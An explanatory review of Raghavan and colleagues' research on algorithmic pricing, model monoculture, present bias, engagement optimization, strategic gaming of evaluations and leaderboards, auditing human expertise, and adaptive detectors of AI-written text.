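Sellers can even profit from using similar pricing algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product. Each firm predicts whether a customer would pay the full price and offers a discount if it predicts they wouldn't. If the firms' algorithms make independent mistakes, a customer whom one firm wrongly quotes the full price may get a discount from the other. If the algorithms make the same mistakes, both firms quote that customer the full price. Jo and colleagues proved that customers are worse off the more the mistakes coincide, as long as both firms follow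 their predictions.

Firms may even give up accuracy to use the same algorithm. Suppose that three-quarters of customers would pay full price, that a full-price sale brings three times the profit of a discounted one, and that a customer who would pay full price takes the higher offer 10% of the time when the two firms offer different prices. Both firms then earn more with identical algorithms that are right 60% of the time than with independent ones that are right 70% of the time.

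In an experiment with California census data, two simulated firms each chose between a more accurate method and a simpler one whose mistakes coincided more. Under some market conditions, both earned more with the simpler method, and neither had a reason to switch.

US law bans agreements to fix prices but generally allows firms to arrive at similar prices independently. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a firm's choice of a less accurate algorithm as possible evidence of collusion, since that choice would normally be against the firm's own interest. Their model shows that such behavior can be profitable, but they have no evidence that real firms do it.

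### Measuring whether models agree too much

Researchers have also reported that separately trained AI models agree with one another too often. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this finding depends heavily on the null model, the pattern of agreement a researcher would expect from independent models.

The simplest null model uses only accuracy. If two models each get 70% of questions right, both should be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results should match on 58%. But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45% right. Both models are still 70% accurate, but their results now match on about 70% of questions, even if their mistakes on any given question are independent.

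Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested how much this matters on two collections of multiple-choice results that earlier researchers had used. HELM covers 72 language models on 14,042 questions, and the other collection, from a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 451 models on 11,994 harder questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers. For each pair of models, they then measured the correlation that these estimates could not explain.

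Adding difficulty to the null model made the unexplained correlations much smaller. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning the models agreed a little less than expected.

Bommasani and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness. Its expected rate depends only on how often each system fails, so people who are hard for any system to assess will raise the ratio. Their finding about shared training data is probably less vulnerable because it concerns how the ratio changes when systems share data.

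However, small correlations don't prove that models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If every model in a sample has the same weakness, the questions it affects look hard, and the analysis attributes the shared failures to the questions' difficulty rather than to the models' similarity.

To demonstrate this, Jo, Garg and Raghavan trained 57 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest used two other methods. When they analyzed only the random forests, they found almost no excess agreement, although all 40 used the same method. The agreement became visible when they added the other models, followed by 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. Similarly, OpenAI's models in HELM looked independent when analyzed alone, but not when analyzed alongside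 other companies' models.

Better data can't settle the question completely. Jo, Garg and Raghavan proved that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model is flexible enough to explain all of the agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal. Question difficulty is a natural candidate, but shared training methods may be what a study is trying to detect.

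One measure of ability describes the HELM models well, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether they are really independent or too similar for the analysis to reveal their shared mistakes. The Hugging Face models, by contrast, formed two clusters that matched neither their overall accuracy nor their strengths in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to reflect the models' developers and families, so Jo, Garg and Raghavan concluded that this collection does contain some monoculture. They recommend that researchers use varied models and questions, justify their null model in advance, and check whether their results hold under other reasonable null models.

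## What algorithms can learn from human behavior

Platforms, schools and hospitals often treat what people do as evidence of what they want or know. Raghavan has studied the limits of such evidence since his first project with Kleinberg, which was about procrastination.

### Planning around impatience

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) compares naive impatient people, who expect to be patient in the future, with sophisticated ones, who know they won't be.

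Suppose someone has to write a report by Saturday. The work takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, but any effort feels twice as large on the day itself. On Thursday, a naive person compares 2 now with 1.5 on Friday and decides to wait. On Friday the work feels like 3, so they wait again and write the report on Saturday, when it takes 2.25. A sophisticated person foresees on Thursday that they would put the work off again on Friday, so they compare 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday and write the report at once.

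Self-knowledge doesn't always help. If the report were due on Friday, the sophisticated person would also wait, at a cost of 1.5 instead of 1. But if immediate costs feel b times as large, a sophisticated person's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible, however complicated the task, while a naive person's can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

The comparison reverses when people are collecting rewards instead of avoiding costs. A naive person always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated person may get only a tiny fraction of it. In these cases, ruling out a few options in advance can greatly reduce the worst possible loss. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017), by the same three researchers, adds to the model people's reluctance to abandon something they have already invested in.

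### A user with two sides

Online platforms commonly use engagement optimization, which means choosing what to show users based on how much they click, watch or scroll. This makes sense if people spend more time on things they value, but people may also consume a lot of something they would rather not be offered. For example, a party guest may empty a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it.

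*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), published in *Management Science* in 2023, models this problem. It assumes that the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, not from exploiting them.

The user views items such as posts or videos one at a time. If an item appeals to their impulsive side, they move on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, their reflective side decides whether to stay, knowing that the impulsive side may take over again later. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. It has four parameters:

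- **Value (v):** the average benefit of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- **Span (q):** the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- **Moreishness (p):** the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.
- **Outside option (W):** what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs the user W. For a whole visit, the averages are therefore:

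Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. For example, suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The platform observes only the number of items viewed, so each change looks like an improvement until the user suddenly quits.

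Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that hooks people may also be better. Suppose the value of an item in the same example is 2 + 2p. Raising p from 0 to 1/2 then increases the net benefit from 2 to 3. Raising it further to 3/4 reduces the benefit to 2, although the user views five items instead of three.

Time spent can also mislead even when users don't act on impulse. With W still at 1, a single video that answers a user's question and is worth 4 gives a net benefit of 3. A series of four videos worth 1.5 each gives a net benefit of only 2, but it keeps the user watching four times as long.

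Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximizing engagement can fail users in the model in only two ways. Either the most engaging content has higher moreishness than the content that is best for the user, or it has a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

### What platforms could measure or change

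A platform can't tell from the length of visits alone whether its content is more like chips or salad. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other sources of evidence, including surveys. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a small one could show whether longer visits leave people more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish.

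A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the table's second row, the user wanted to view two items but viewed three. But eliminating regretted use is the wrong goal, since people who never visit also have no regretted use.

If visits get longer while the number of users falls, the content may be driving some people away and hooking the rest.

Design changes can help users and reveal what kind of content they are viewing. A suggested break has little effect on someone who is still interested, but it gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many people leave at breaks, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay removes that chance to leave, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

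Offering more recommendations gives the reflective side better options, but it also increases the chance that one of them tempts the impulsive side. A platform that chooses the number by testing which gets the most engagement will therefore tend to offer too many, although the model allows exceptions.

The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate its parameters for any real platform. They cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. These results fit the model but don't test its explanation. The model also leaves out habit formation, which may be a major cause of overuse.

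Raghavan told ACM in 2022 that he hoped for algorithms that give people more agency and help them make better choices. In his MIT EECS profile, he argues that even someone who cares only about a company's interests should care about users' long-term satisfaction. If researchers can find evidence for this, he hopes to push for healthier platforms without first resolving conflicts of interest between companies and users. "Of course, this is idealistic," he adds, but he thinks enough people at these companies want to make everyone happier and lack only the tools.

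His model only partly supports this hope. In the table, a company that earns money from time spent would do best with a moreishness of 2/3, where users gain nothing but still come. It has more reason to keep moreishness lower if users have different outside options. Someone with an outside option of 1.2 instead of 1, for example, would quit once moreishness passed about 0.57.

### Real improvement and gaming

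Test scores can mislead a teacher much as clicks can mislead a platform. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Kleinberg and Raghavan distinguish effort that improves what an evaluator cares about from effort that improves only the measurement. Earlier work in computer science had mostly treated any strategic response as undesirable, but people have no reason to improve under a rule whose outcome they can't influence.

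Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. Suppose that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, students do best to cheat on it. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating earns 3, so students do best to study.

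This works because a student would need 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in all, to match an hour of studying. If cheating added 5 points an hour instead, 24 minutes of each would be enough. The student could then use the remaining 12 minutes of the hour to raise the scores further, so no grading rule that rewards higher scores could get this student to study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If some rule that rewards higher scores can produce the effort an evaluator wants, a weighted sum of the scores can too, and an efficient algorithm can find the weights. However, the evaluator has to know how effort turns into scores, and the people being evaluated have to respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), by other researchers, considers people who don't fully know the rule.

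AI companies can game evaluations too. On the website Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Raghavan co-wrote, shows that a company can benefit from entering the same model more than once, because each copy gets another chance at a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies of its model, its chance rises to about 53%.

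In simulations based on Arena's rankings from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The proposed remedy is to make each company rank its own models before seeing the votes, and to cap each model's score at the lowest score among those the company ranked above it. Having to commit to one copy this early removes nearly all the benefit of entering others.

### When doctors know something a score does not

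Human decisions can also contain information that is missing from an algorithm's data. Raghavan has studied how to detect it with Devavrat Shah, also at MIT, and Rohan Alur, a PhD student they both advise. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) points out that an expert may know something useful and still make worse predictions overall than an algorithm, for example by being inconsistent, so comparing their accuracy isn't enough to detect this information.

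Their test uses pairs of cases that are identical in the algorithm's data. If the expert knows nothing more about them, swapping the expert's two decisions should be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them. The researchers swap decisions at random across many pairs, count the mistakes, and repeat this many times. If the real decisions almost always contain fewer mistakes than the shuffled ones, the expert is probably using information missing from that data.

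They applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. A decision to hospitalize counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as a mistake if they died or had to be readmitted within that time.

By this standard, the doctors were very cautious. They hospitalized 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. They hospitalized 99% of the patients who did, but sent home only 24% of those who did not. If they had hospitalized only patients with a Glasgow-Blatchford Score above 1, they would have hospitalized 98% of the first group and sent home 33% of the second.

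Yet the doctors knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine of the score's inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair usually made no difference to the number of mistakes. Of the 44 swaps that did, 42 would have added mistakes and 2 would have removed them. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions did as well as the real ones. One possible reason is that doctors can ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not an input to the score.

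The result means that no algorithm using only those nine inputs could capture everything the doctors knew, but one with more data might. The study compared the doctors' past decisions with what the score would have recommended. It did not test what happens when doctors see a recommendation and can reject it, so it does not show that they should be free to overrule the score.

Exact matches are rare in more detailed data, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases that no algorithm in a given class can usefully tell apart. They then check whether human judgment helps within each group. In diagnosing patients from X-rays, human judgment could improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method can identify these patients in advance.

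*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to divide the bleeding patients into seven groups. Doctors' decisions still carried information within groups. But when the researchers added those decisions to the predictions for 724 patients set aside for testing, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

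The groups may still be useful for deciding when to ask a doctor. One policy leaves decisions about one group of patients to doctors and automates the other 86% of decisions. It would have reduced the share of patients without a bad outcome who were hospitalized unnecessarily from 77% to 54%. But it would have caught only 97.4% of patients with a bad outcome, while clinical guidelines call for at least 99%.

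A more cautious policy automatically hospitalizes the highest-risk group, about 8% of patients, and leaves the rest to doctors. Its results were identical to the doctors' because the doctors had already hospitalized everyone in that group. The researchers also compared 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so the ones that looked best may have done so partly by luck.

### Detectors that age

Software that detects AI-written text has to learn from behavior that keeps changing. Most detectors learn from a fixed collection of human and AI writing. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, studied three ways such a collection goes out of date: people disguise AI text, companies release new models, and human writing changes.

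Their alternative is to retrain the detector on the texts people submit to it, without knowing who wrote them. In the main version, the detector also has a collection of writing known to be human. It learns to classify all of that writing as human, while doing the same for as few of the submitted texts as possible. AI models tend to write alike, so their texts are easier to recognize in a large batch than one at a time.

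The researchers tested this mainly on abstracts of scientific papers and AI-written versions of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96% of ordinary AI text but only 27% of text disguised to evade it. The adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text. The researchers then simulated a contest in which they attacked each new version of the detectors. By the third round, a conventional detector caught 49% of the AI text despite being retrained after each attack, while the adaptive one caught 99%.

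Text from new models was hard to detect even when it wasn't disguised. Soon after OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the model's abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written. Detection improved substantially after an update in May. Pangram had reported detecting 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text. Ren and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, though their prompts and type of text may have been unfamiliar to the detector.

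To measure changes in human writing, they imagined that AI writing tools had become common after 2010, so a detector could learn only from older human text. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text then classified 15.1% of sentences in abstracts from 2020 as AI-written, although almost none could have been. These errors are especially worrying because they can lead to false accusations. A version of the adaptive detector that learned from known AI text deteriorated less over the decade, but it was worse at catching AI writing.

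The adaptive approach has its own limits. It needs a batch that contains enough similar AI text, so it offers little help to a teacher who has only a single suspicious essay. It also depends on human and AI writing remaining different. If they became identical, no detector could do better than chance. People may already be picking up habits from the AI text they read, and researchers have few affordable ways to obtain recent writing that they can be sure is human.

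MIT Sloan quoted Raghavan as saying, "It isn't entirely clear if this will be a solvable problem." He and his co-authors now want to build better benchmarks for repeatedly testing detectors as writing changes.
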